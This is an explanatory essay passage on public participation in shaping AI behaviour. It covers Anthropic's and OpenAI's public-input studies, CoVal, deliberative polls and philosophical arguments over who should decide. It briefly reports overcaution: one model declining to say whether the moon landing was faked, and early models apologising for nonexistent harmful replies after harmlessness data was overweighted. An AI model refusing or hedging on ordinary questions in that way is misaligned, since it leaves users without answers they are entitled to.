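2. Participants used Polis, a website for large online consultations, to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. Once they had voted on 30, they could add their own.
3. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, repetitive, irrelevant or technically impossible to follow, which left 275.
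4. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
5. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
6. It merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses.

The score in step 4 is called group-aware consensus. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

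Score = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

The cutoff turned out to be 0.723. If 86% of each group support a statement, it scores 0.74 and is included. If everyone in group A but only 72% of group B support it, it scores 0.72 and is excluded, even though its average support across the two groups is also 86%. This makes it harder for one group to impose its wishes on the other.

The rule also leaves out the disputes that most need settling. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution included neither. A chatbot will still face cases where individual and collective interests conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

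When Anthropic merged similar statements, it was also deciding how much each idea would count. It combined three participants' statements against racism and sexism into one principle, which kept repetition from giving the idea extra weight. But people may repeat an idea because many of them care about it. Anthropic debated this and wasn't sure it had made the right choice.

### What the public's constitution changed

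About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

To see whether this mattered, the team trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The models scored almost the same on tests of language (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with especially large differences for disability and physical appearance.

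The two published accounts differ on safety. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found the models. The paper reports a lead of 22 Elo points for Anthropic's version, only just statistically significant, on a measure it labels "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. It therefore isn't clear which model people found safer. The difference was small either way, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

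The models behaved differently in some conversations. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. Yet the public model seems to have declined more often when asked for political opinions. Both behaviors fit a constitution that values objectivity, since a model can state facts firmly without giving opinions.

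No test directly measured how well either model followed its constitution, and technical settings also had a large effect on how the models behaved. Early versions answered the message "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, because the team had given too much weight to training data about harmlessness. The team fixed the problem by reducing that weight, which the public had not voted on.

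### Who shaped Claude's 2026 constitution?

Anthropic credits Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors of the constitution it published in January 2026, and also credits other named contributors, "several Claude models" and many more people. It thanks colleagues and external reviewers as well. Willison (2026) noticed that the fifteen external reviewers listed included a Catholic priest and a bishop with a background in moral theology.

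Such reviewers may spot problems that engineers would miss, but fifteen people can't represent the public. The credits list no public vote like the one in 2023. The interviews with 81,000 Claude users took place only a month before publication, so they probably had little influence on the text.

The public's clearest role comes after Anthropic publishes the document. The company says that publication lets people distinguish intended from unintended behaviour and give useful feedback. This helps because people can't object to rules they haven't seen, but Anthropic decides which feedback to act on.

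The new format may also make public drafting harder. The 2023 constitution was a list of short principles that people could accept or reject one at a time. The 2026 document includes long explanations and runs to over 35,000 tokens, the units of text a language model reads. Voting on each sentence separately could produce contradictions, as in the lock-picking example.

Lawfare says it is unclear what Claude's constitution will mean for ordinary people, and suggests that this depends partly on which outsiders help shape it. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make the text difficult to amend, because it is still an early draft and public debate has barely begun. Keeping it easy to amend is sensible while Anthropic is still finding mistakes, but it also lets the company quickly remove a rule that people have come to rely on.

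### How OpenAI turned rankings into proposals

Anthropic had asked people to suggest rules. OpenAI instead showed people examples of chatbot responses and tried to infer rules from their reactions (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). It wanted to find out where the public disagreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. The study had six steps:

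1. OpenAI selected invented requests to a chatbot for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response.
2. For each request, participants saw four responses. Three represented different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.
3. Each person ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 requests, explained the rankings and rated criteria for a good response.
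4. A separate model, the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same responses according to the Spec.
5. Researchers looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned them into proposed changes.
6. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals.

On average, people agreed with the Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

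OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought the Ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs that a user was suicidal, a concern the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

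### What OpenAI adopted, rejected and deferred

During the review, staff weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the rankings couldn't show. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the results for three proposals, and LLMBase has a similar account:

| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
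| Clarify the rule on political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The permission applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Rejected | It could enable political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work |

The adopted change was modest because the Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording appears in the version dated 27 October (OpenAI, 2025), which still forbade content designed to manipulate the politics of particular people or groups and still allowed erotica only in limited circumstances.

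One of the Spec's examples shows why OpenAI was reluctant to allow tailored political content. A 41-year-old father of two girls plans to vote for candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant may give him relevant information and the general case for candidate Y, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that someone who wanted to manipulate such a man could pretend to be him. Participants ranking four replies to one father would have had little reason to consider this risk.

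OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The ban on targeted political manipulation is at the highest level. The public therefore has a better chance of changing defaults than hard rules.

### What 80% agreement means

The 80% figure does not measure public support for the Model Spec. Participants never read the Spec during the study, and people can agree with a verdict without accepting the rule behind it. For example, someone may prefer a balanced answer about universal basic income because they think the evidence is mixed, but not want one about whether vaccines work.

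OpenAI also chose the requests and supplied all four responses, so someone who disliked every response still had to rank one first. The requests were meant to be contentious, and agreement might have been higher on ordinary ones, so the figure isn't necessarily too high. But it would probably have been different if someone else had chosen the requests.

The result is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the Ranker on data about human preferences. That training may explain part of its agreement with participants. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would test this. If it still agreed with participants 78% of the time, the Spec would explain little of the agreement. If the figure counts pairs of responses, even random rankings would match half of them.

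Average agreement can also hide a dissatisfied minority. It would be 80% if everyone disagreed with the Ranker a fifth of the time, or if four-fifths of people always agreed with it and the rest never did. OpenAI would need to respond very differently in each case.

OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the changes it had inferred from their rankings. It lists this as a limitation of the study, but could have fixed it with one more questionnaire.

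### CoVal and the reasons for disagreement

Rankings show which response someone prefers, but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same study to examine people's reasons. For each request, participants had rated six possible criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After removing unclear and irrelevant material, the researchers had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

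Many of these criteria conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was that it should include Islamic context. For a request from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued, the criteria with positive ratings included both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that didn't scold him.

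OpenAI released the data in two versions. The full version includes criteria that conflict, while the core version has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. In the hiring case, the core version omits both the moral objection and the neutral tone. Under its criteria, the model should warn about the law, challenge sexist stereotypes, mention the advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements for men only.

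Even the criteria in the core version can conflict. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with the second criterion, but a parent from a conservative church probably wouldn't consider it neutral.

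The full version gives each criterion a weight equal to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If one person adds a criterion and rates it 10, and nobody else has a chance to rate it, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10, so one person with a strong preference can count as much as 16 with moderate ones. The researchers accept that no single method of combining ratings is correct.

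They tested the criteria with 982 people, some from the original study and some new, who each ranked three responses to each of up to 20 requests. Scores from the core version put 76% of pairs in the same order as the group's combined ranking. But the scores predicted an individual's choice between two responses slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this difference is noise, since many responses had similar scores. Even so, a company can match a crowd's overall ranking fairly well and still give many people an answer they like less.

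Hitzig and colleagues report that the GPT-5 models they tested generally met two of CoVal's four core criteria, a less flattering result than the 80% figure. The two results measure different things, because the 80% figure compared people's rankings with the Model Spec, while CoVal looked at what models actually wrote. A high CoVal score isn't always desirable, since a model can raise its score by satisfying the participants' prejudices.

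### Meta's experiment with discussion

Neither company's study involved much discussion. Participants on Polis could vote on one another's statements, and those in OpenAI's study didn't see one another's criteria. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to try deliberative polling, which surveys people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it.

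Meta consulted several thousand people from over 30 countries on proposals for dealing with bullying and harassment on its services. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, they discussed general policies, not changes to a particular AI system such as the algorithm that selects posts for a newsfeed. One of the project's advisers suggested that Meta could have given participants more power over the decision. Meta later indicated that it might use the same method for generative AI.

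The institute calls the forum a useful "proof of concept". Its account doesn't cover how participants' opinions shifted or whether Meta changed any product, so it is good evidence only that a company can organise a discussion on this scale. A much smaller pilot by Google DeepMind and the RSA, a British charity, had fewer than 30 participants. A small group can spend longer on a difficult question, but it is less likely to include anyone who resembles a particular user in Kenya or Chile.

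### Obstacles inside the companies

Between spring 2022 and the following winter, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine people who worked on participation in commercial labs, along with three outside experts. The interviewees named 19 methods, from surveys to cooperatives, but said labs used them only occasionally. The most common was consultation, usually late in development. In several cases, a company had consulted specialists in law, education or health instead of the public.

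The interviewees described four main obstacles:

- Participation takes time and money, while product teams have tight deadlines.
- The staff who organise it often work separately from those who build the product.
- They worry about exploiting the people who take part.
- Companies have little reason to share their methods or what they have learned.

One employee said that specialists signed confidentiality agreements and that the company owned the resulting work. Another said that the public "doesn't meaningfully participate" and that the staff didn't either.

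A third would have spent more time on public engagement if the company's language model had not needed serious improvements in truthfulness. This is a reasonable defence, because a company does not need a representative sample to learn that people dislike false answers.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, but later projects suggest that some have eased. Anthropic and OpenAI both released data from their studies, and Anthropic published a long list of its doubts and mistakes. OpenAI's researchers also worked directly with the staff who reviewed the Spec. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose changes to it, and dozens of people have contributed text.

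OpenAI called its 2025 study an early-stage experiment, and Anthropic had described its own study in similar words two years earlier. Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI, so an outside group would struggle to repeat the project. Both companies had already decided to build a chatbot when they asked people how it should behave.

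### Keeping the final word

The companies can argue that imperfect public input is better than none, and their studies partly support this. Anthropic's constitution had no specific focus on accessibility until the company asked the public, and the model trained on the public's version showed less bias. In OpenAI's study, participants' reactions suggested that the company should clarify some of its wording.

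There is also a case for letting the company make the final decision. It can see risks that participants can't, as the example of the father shows, and people will hold it responsible if a model causes harm. A sample of 1,000 people who read English also has no mandate from everyone else. If 600 of them wanted a model to help with political targeting, the people targeted could fairly object that nobody had elected those 600.

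But a company that makes the final decision also chooses the participants, the questions and how to combine the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that when a company sets such narrow terms, participation can become "mere rubberstamping". Critics of participation-washing would add that a company can advertise that it listened, regardless of what it does next.

OpenAI adopted a clarification of a rule it already had, and it rejected or deferred the two proposals that would have allowed something new. A company that listened carefully and had good reasons might make these decisions, but so might one that accepted only what it already believed. The best evidence of public influence would be a company adopting a change that its own staff had initially opposed.

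OpenAI did give reasons, which people can challenge. For example, someone who thinks the father should get the argument he asked for can propose a safeguard against impostors. A company could go further by announcing before a study which rules are open to change and how much support a change would need, then asking participants to approve the final wording. It could also set a decision date for each deferred proposal, since an indefinite delay has the same effect on users as a refusal.

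## Who has the right to decide for society?

Critics who think that AI companies shouldn't have the final word on how their models behave usually rely on a short moral argument:

1. People have a right to a say in decisions that substantially affect them.
2. Some decisions in designing AI systems substantially affect people outside the design team.
3. So those people have a right to a say in those decisions.

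The second premise is true of several systems described earlier. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm chose to predict cost, which moved sick Black patients down the list for extra care. The premise isn't true of the colour of a dispatcher's screen, so the argument supports giving people a say in only some design decisions.

The first premise, which philosophers call the all-affected principle, is too broad. Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice will affect all four deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on whom she marries. A company might argue that it has the same freedom over its software. The argument is plausible for a video game, which people can ignore, but not for software that decides how soon an ambulance comes, because residents have a claim to that service and can't get it elsewhere. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only decisions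 about things that people have a claim to or can't reasonably avoid.

"A say" is also vague. Hardly anyone would give each resident a veto or deny residents the right to write a letter, but people disagree about how much influence residents should have between those extremes.

### Does being heard matter in itself?

Suppose the ambulance engineers choose rule B without asking anyone, and residents would have chosen the same rule after a long discussion. If participation matters only because it leads to better systems, nobody has lost anything.

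Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that the residents have still lost something. They hold that people should be able to relate to one another as equals, and that those who shape others' lives without listening to them don't treat them as equals. In their view, a procedure is fair only if people have a chance to be heard and the decision-makers are willing to consider their needs and show that willingness.

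Wielinga and Buijsman support this partly with research on what people consider fair. In a 2019 experiment, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the groups may have concluded that no better division existed, in which case the groups cared about the outcome after all.

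The experiment also measured only whether people *felt* the process was fair. A skilful official can make residents feel heard and then ignore them, so the moral argument can't rest on such findings alone. The argument does explain why someone might object to a good decision, as an adult might object if a stranger arranged an excellent holiday for him without asking.

### The boundary problem

If everyone affected should have a say, somebody has to work out who they are. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, quotes Robert Dahl's complaint in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes the three main answers that theorists have since proposed:

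- **All affected:** everyone whom the decision affects should have a say.
- **All subjected:** everyone who is subject to the decision should have a say, for instance because the law compels them to obey it.
- **Affinity:** people with shared national, social or cultural ties should decide together.

These principles would give different groups a say over Amsterdam's welfare algorithm. The all-subjected principle would include everyone bound by Dutch welfare law, including migrants without Dutch nationality. The all-affected principle would also include people such as an applicant's sister abroad who lends him money while investigators hold up his payments. The affinity principle might exclude the migrants, who had the most to fear from a biased system.

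In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin identified a deeper problem with the all-affected principle. Who is affected depends on what people decide, and that depends on who takes part. Suppose the ambulance town considers lending spare ambulances to a neighbouring town at night. The neighbours will get help sooner if it agrees, but their service will stay the same if it refuses or if nobody raises the idea. On a narrow reading, the neighbours are entitled to a vote only if the town decides to lend the ambulances, which nobody can know before the vote.

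Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Because a town could in principle put almost anything on its agenda, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

Decisions about general-purpose AI come close to this even without Goodin's reasoning. When an American company decides what its chatbot may say about vaccines, it affects parents in Kenya who use the chatbot and their neighbours' children, who don't use it. A company that releases a powerful model for anyone to download can't take it back, so people born in 2040 may have to live with the consequences. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent future generations. A proxy can safely assume that they won't want an epidemic, but it would be much harder to say how much privacy they would give up to avoid one, and nobody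 can ask them.

The boundary problem means that a list of "the affected" is never neutral, because whoever draws it up has already made part of the decision. This doesn't refute the argument for participation, since every democracy has to draw a line somewhere and most do so tolerably well. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds that theorists have concentrated too narrowly on who takes part, and that one also has to settle where a decision applies and which issues the group may decide. This matters for AI, because who should take part is fairly clear when residents may decide only where the town's ambulances wait, but not at all clear when an assembly may decide anything about AI.

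### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that AI should be under democratic control, but he opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five reasons:

- **The moral grounds are weak.** Participation is expensive, so it needs a justification. One would be that AI coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or draws them into a cooperative system. Himmelreich argues that AI doesn't create these conditions. If a court uses software to help sentence people, it is the court that coerces them, and it did so before it had the software.
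- **It is redundant.** Parliaments, courts and regulators already govern much of what AI does.
- **It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.** The most marginalised people have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so those who turn up will tend to be better off.
- **It is morally short-sighted.** The public overlooks some problems, and participation creates new ones.
- **It is the wrong response to injustice.** Advocates often want participation because AI has harmed oppressed groups, but Himmelreich thinks it is the wrong remedy for this, both in theory and in practice.

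The time residents spend in meetings could add up quickly. Suppose a city uses 50 AI systems and holds six two-hour meetings about each, with 20 residents at every meeting. That takes 12,000 hours, roughly what seven people work in a year. A retired lawyer may enjoy the meetings, but a cleaner with two jobs and a small child probably can't attend, even though the welfare algorithm is more likely to flag her for investigation.

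Participation can also fail to correct an injustice. The hospital patients had a claim to care that matched their illness, even if others outvoted them. A majority of patients might have preferred the biased version if it moved them up the queue.

Himmelreich would instead make existing institutions more democratic, especially the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions. For a welfare algorithm, this might mean that elected councillors must approve it, the agency must publish its reasons, and applicants can appeal to someone who can overrule the software. These reforms would also protect people who never attend a meeting.

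### Does AI coerce anyone?

Two papers from Delft University of Technology respond to Himmelreich. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) agree with him that participation is costly and that involving everyone is neither practical nor desirable. They want representative groups to take part instead, and think this would be worth the cost.

Their main disagreement is about coercion. Even if no single AI system forces people to do anything new, hospitals, banks and courts have adopted so many of these systems that nobody can live an ordinary life without being subject to them. They also reject the idea that only the surrounding institutions have pervasive effects. Designers build values into a system, for instance when they define "fair", and the system then spreads those values through society.

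The argument about coercion may prove too much. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, but few demand a part in designing its transformers. They expect their government to regulate the power company, which is much closer to what Himmelreich recommends. So the unavoidability of AI is a good reason for democratic control, but it isn't enough to show that people should take part in design.

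Wielinga and Buijsman give two examples that are harder for Himmelreich to dismiss. One is social media, which could not have had such pervasive effects without the algorithms that choose what people see. The other is Dutch local government, where civil servants often introduce algorithms on their own authority. If elected politicians never made the decision, participation isn't duplicating their work. Himmelreich could reply that councillors should make these decisions. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that an algorithm ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens in the same way, but they add that it could still oppress a minority whose views the government had ignored.

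Both sides want democratic control but disagree about whether elections, appeals and published reasons are enough without also hearing directly from the people most at risk. The Amsterdam case is some evidence that they aren't, because the Participation Council objected to discrimination months before the city's analysts tested the first model for bias. But the Council was a public institution, so Himmelreich could answer that the city should have given it more power.

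Part of the dispute is about what "democratizing AI" means. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, distinguishes making AI easier to use, involving more people in developing it, and governing it democratically. She notes that Himmelreich addresses only one form of democratic governance, so his objections don't count against all "democratization". She also warns of "democracy washing", where the friendly label discourages people from examining what a company is doing. A firm that offers everyone a cheap chatbot widens access without giving users any control. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments they consider misconceptions, but accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks.

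### Participation at the developer's pleasure

Maas and Moreno Inglés also criticise the advocates of participation. They compare people who take part at a company's invitation to the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who may treat them well but can stop at any time. A developer can likewise decide whom to invite, which suggestions to use and when to stop listening, so holding workshops does not reduce its power.

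They want the law to give participation "teeth". The introduction to the European Union's AI Act says that developers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", which leaves the developer to decide what is relevant. Maas and Moreno Inglés don't think that a law could list the right stakeholders for every system, since even two hospitals in one country may work differently. They propose three requirements instead:

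- An independent person or body, trained in involving stakeholders, must take part in the design process and advise on whom to include.
- Developers must disclose what stakeholders told them and show how they used it.
- Stakeholders must be able to contest how the developers treated their contributions.

This would have helped the Participation Council, because the city would have had to answer the council's wider objections as well as the one about year of birth. If the developer appoints and pays the independent body, however, the body will have an incentive to recommend stakeholders who are likely to agree with the developer.

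Maas and Moreno Inglés also argue that the power to decide comes from ownership, and that most writing on participation neglects this. They cite a report that deals by big technology companies accounted for two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Workshops do not change who owns the computers. They want to explore alternatives, including cooperatives owned by workers or users, and public ownership at the lowest practical level, from the neighbourhood to the whole world. They admit that nobody has a clear plan for bringing these about.

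Shared ownership would give people power that a company couldn't withdraw, but it wouldn't settle disagreements like the one between residents of the ambulance town's centre and those on its outskirts.

### Four candidates for the final word

Someone has to decide when the discussion ends. The main candidates are the developers, independent experts, the people most affected and the general public. The public can act through elected legislatures or through citizens' assemblies, which are randomly selected groups that study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Each candidate has obvious weaknesses:

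| | Knowledge | Accountability | Equal standing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know the system best, and often know little about the lives it affects | To owners, customers and courts | Outsiders have none | Hours or days |
| Experts | Strong in their own fields | To employers and colleagues | Most people have no say | Days or weeks |
| People most affected | Know what the harm is like, and may not know the software | To others in their position, if those people chose them | Good within the group, poor outside it | Weeks or months |
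| Legislatures | Depend on advisers | Voters can remove them | Each citizen has a vote | Months or years |
| Citizens' assemblies | Learn from briefings | Nobody can vote them out | Everyone has a similar chance of selection | Months |

Developers have a strong claim to decide in an emergency. If engineers learn that a model is helping people make a poison, they should restrict it at once and explain the decision afterward. But having to act quickly on one question doesn't give a company the right to settle less urgent ones, such as whether a chatbot may tailor political arguments to a voter's fears. The company has its own interest in the answer, and voters can't remove its managers.

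Experts should prevail on questions of fact. Americans also trust them more than they trust companies or the government to make decisions about AI, as the polls described earlier show. But a toxicologist has no special authority on how much privacy people should give up to prevent poisonings.

The usual objection to asking the public is that AI moves too fast. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and concludes that governance can't lag years behind. An assembly that spends six months on one model may deliver its advice after the company has replaced that model. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* argues that people often use such objections to sideline democratic control. Both have a point. An assembly would be a poor way to approve each new model, but it could still advise on questions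 that outlast any one model, such as whether a machine should pretend to be human.

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts decide how to carry them out. This is a sensible starting point, but the two jobs overlap. In the ambulance example, an expert who sets the target at 8 minutes rather than 15 also decides which part of town waits. Experts should therefore have to consult the public again whenever two reasonable ways of carrying out its wishes would help different people.

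No candidate does well enough on all four tests to make every decision. Developers can handle emergencies if they must afterwards justify what they did. Legislatures, perhaps advised by an assembly, should set the rules that bind everyone, because voters can remove legislators who get them wrong. People at serious risk from a particular system need a way to challenge it without having to win a majority.

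### When a fair sample and the people at risk disagree

Many proposals recommend consulting both a representative sample of the public and the people most affected, as though they would give similar advice. Meg Young (2025) argues in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* that developers should start with those most likely to be harmed. She warns that a representative sample can dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake.

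Suppose a company has to decide whether its chatbot should alert emergency services whenever a user seems suicidal. It asks 100 randomly chosen adults, five of whom have recently had suicidal thoughts. Most of the other 95 vote for alerts, because they can't bear the idea of someone dying while a machine does nothing. The company then asks 100 people who have been suicidal, and most vote against. They say they confided in the chatbot because nobody would turn up at their door, and that they would otherwise have told no one.

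The company should first find out whether alerts save lives, a question nobody should settle by voting. But suppose alerts would save a few people a year and send police to the homes of thousands who didn't need them. The two groups could accept these figures and still disagree.

People who have been suicidal can say that they would suffer the consequences of a mistake, while most of the sample would be giving up somebody else's privacy. People in the sample can answer that anyone may become suicidal or love someone who does, and that others are affected too, such as a heart attack patient whose ambulance is out on a false alarm. Survivors can't speak for those who died. Bereaved parents are among the people most affected, and many of them might want the alerts.

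Young accepts that consulting the people most at risk won't represent everyone, but expects the resulting changes to protect everyone else as well. That is often true. For example, a fraud detector that makes fewer false accusations is better for all honest applicants. But here, changes that protect one person expose another.

The company could require a majority in both groups, but if they disagreed, the existing rule would stay and whichever group preferred it would win. It could also look for a compromise, such as letting users name a friend for the chatbot to contact, although someone would still have to choose the default. If no compromise works, the representative group has the better claim to make a rule for everyone. It should first hear the people at risk in a separate meeting, answer their objections in writing, and need more than a bare majority to override them.

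### A jury whose advice a regulator used

Polls give only a broad idea of what people think about competing proposals, as Frazier and Tang (2026) note in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. An assembly can ask people what they would give up. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, worked with the Alan Turing Institute to organise two citizens' juries (small citizens' assemblies) of 18 people each. For five days, the jurors discussed how much accuracy to give up in an AI system so that it can explain its decisions.

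Most jurors put accuracy first when AI was used to diagnose strokes or match donated kidneys to patients. They cared more about getting an explanation when it was used to choose job applicants or deal with offenders. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, but a rejected applicant may want to know what to improve or whether the employer treated her fairly.

The regulator and the institute published guidance in 2020 that reflected the jurors' view. They advised organisations to consider the setting, the urgency of the decision and its effect on the person when choosing what to explain. The regulator might have reached this conclusion without the juries, and the guidance isn't a binding code. But the juries had the advantage, which many public exercises lack, of advising on a document that was already being written.

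### Three proposals from 2026

Three newer proposals would give the public influence over the most powerful models. They are more ambitious than the local American efforts Rose also lists, which include a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wants a council of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose constitutions for AI models. Frazier (2026) describes the plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*:

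1. Members train for three months, then serve for two years.
2. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public propose constitutions. A public proposal needs 100,000 signatures.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, checks the proposals for gaps and serious risks and tests how models trained on them behave.
4. The council selects three constitutions, but doesn't write them.
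5. A company that wants federal contracts requiring this standard must train a model on one of the three. Other companies are free to ignore them.

Government contracts are valuable, so the council would have more power than the participants in Anthropic's or OpenAI's studies. Frazier also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the standard.

The details could weaken the council considerably. Companies could propose their own constitutions and then adopt whichever of the three chosen ones suited them best, so the council might change very little. The voting rule could also shut out a large minority. If 60 members support three similar constitutions, 40 support a different one and everyone can vote for three, the 60 will choose all three. A proportional rule would let the 40 choose one. Selecting members purely at random could also leave small groups unrepresented, since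 a group that makes up 1% of the population would have a 37% chance of having nobody on the council.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

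They argue that companies and countries are in a "stag hunt", named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose two rivals each get 4 points if both slow down. A rival who races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who slows down alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other side will slow down, slowing down is the better bet when:

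4 × p > 3

Each side therefore has to be more than 75% sure that the other will hold back. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If four rivals decide independently and a company is 90% sure of each, it is only 66% sure that all four will hold back. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires inspections and a witness every side believes. Inspectors who are hired by the companies and use the companies' own definitions of risk can't fully reassure a rival government.

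This reasoning depends on how many points each outcome is worth. If racing alone were worth 5, each side would do better by racing whatever it believed about the other, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but the plan works only if officials in Washington and Beijing agree with them. Equal representation could make their agreement harder to get. If an assembly of 100 matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States.

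The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, has a more modest aim. It wants to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next round of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and by September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. The assemblies would inform talks between governments rather than make binding decisions. This makes the plan easier for governments to accept, but it also makes it easy for them to ignore what the assemblies recommend. Governments could reduce that risk by promising, before any assembly meets, to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date.
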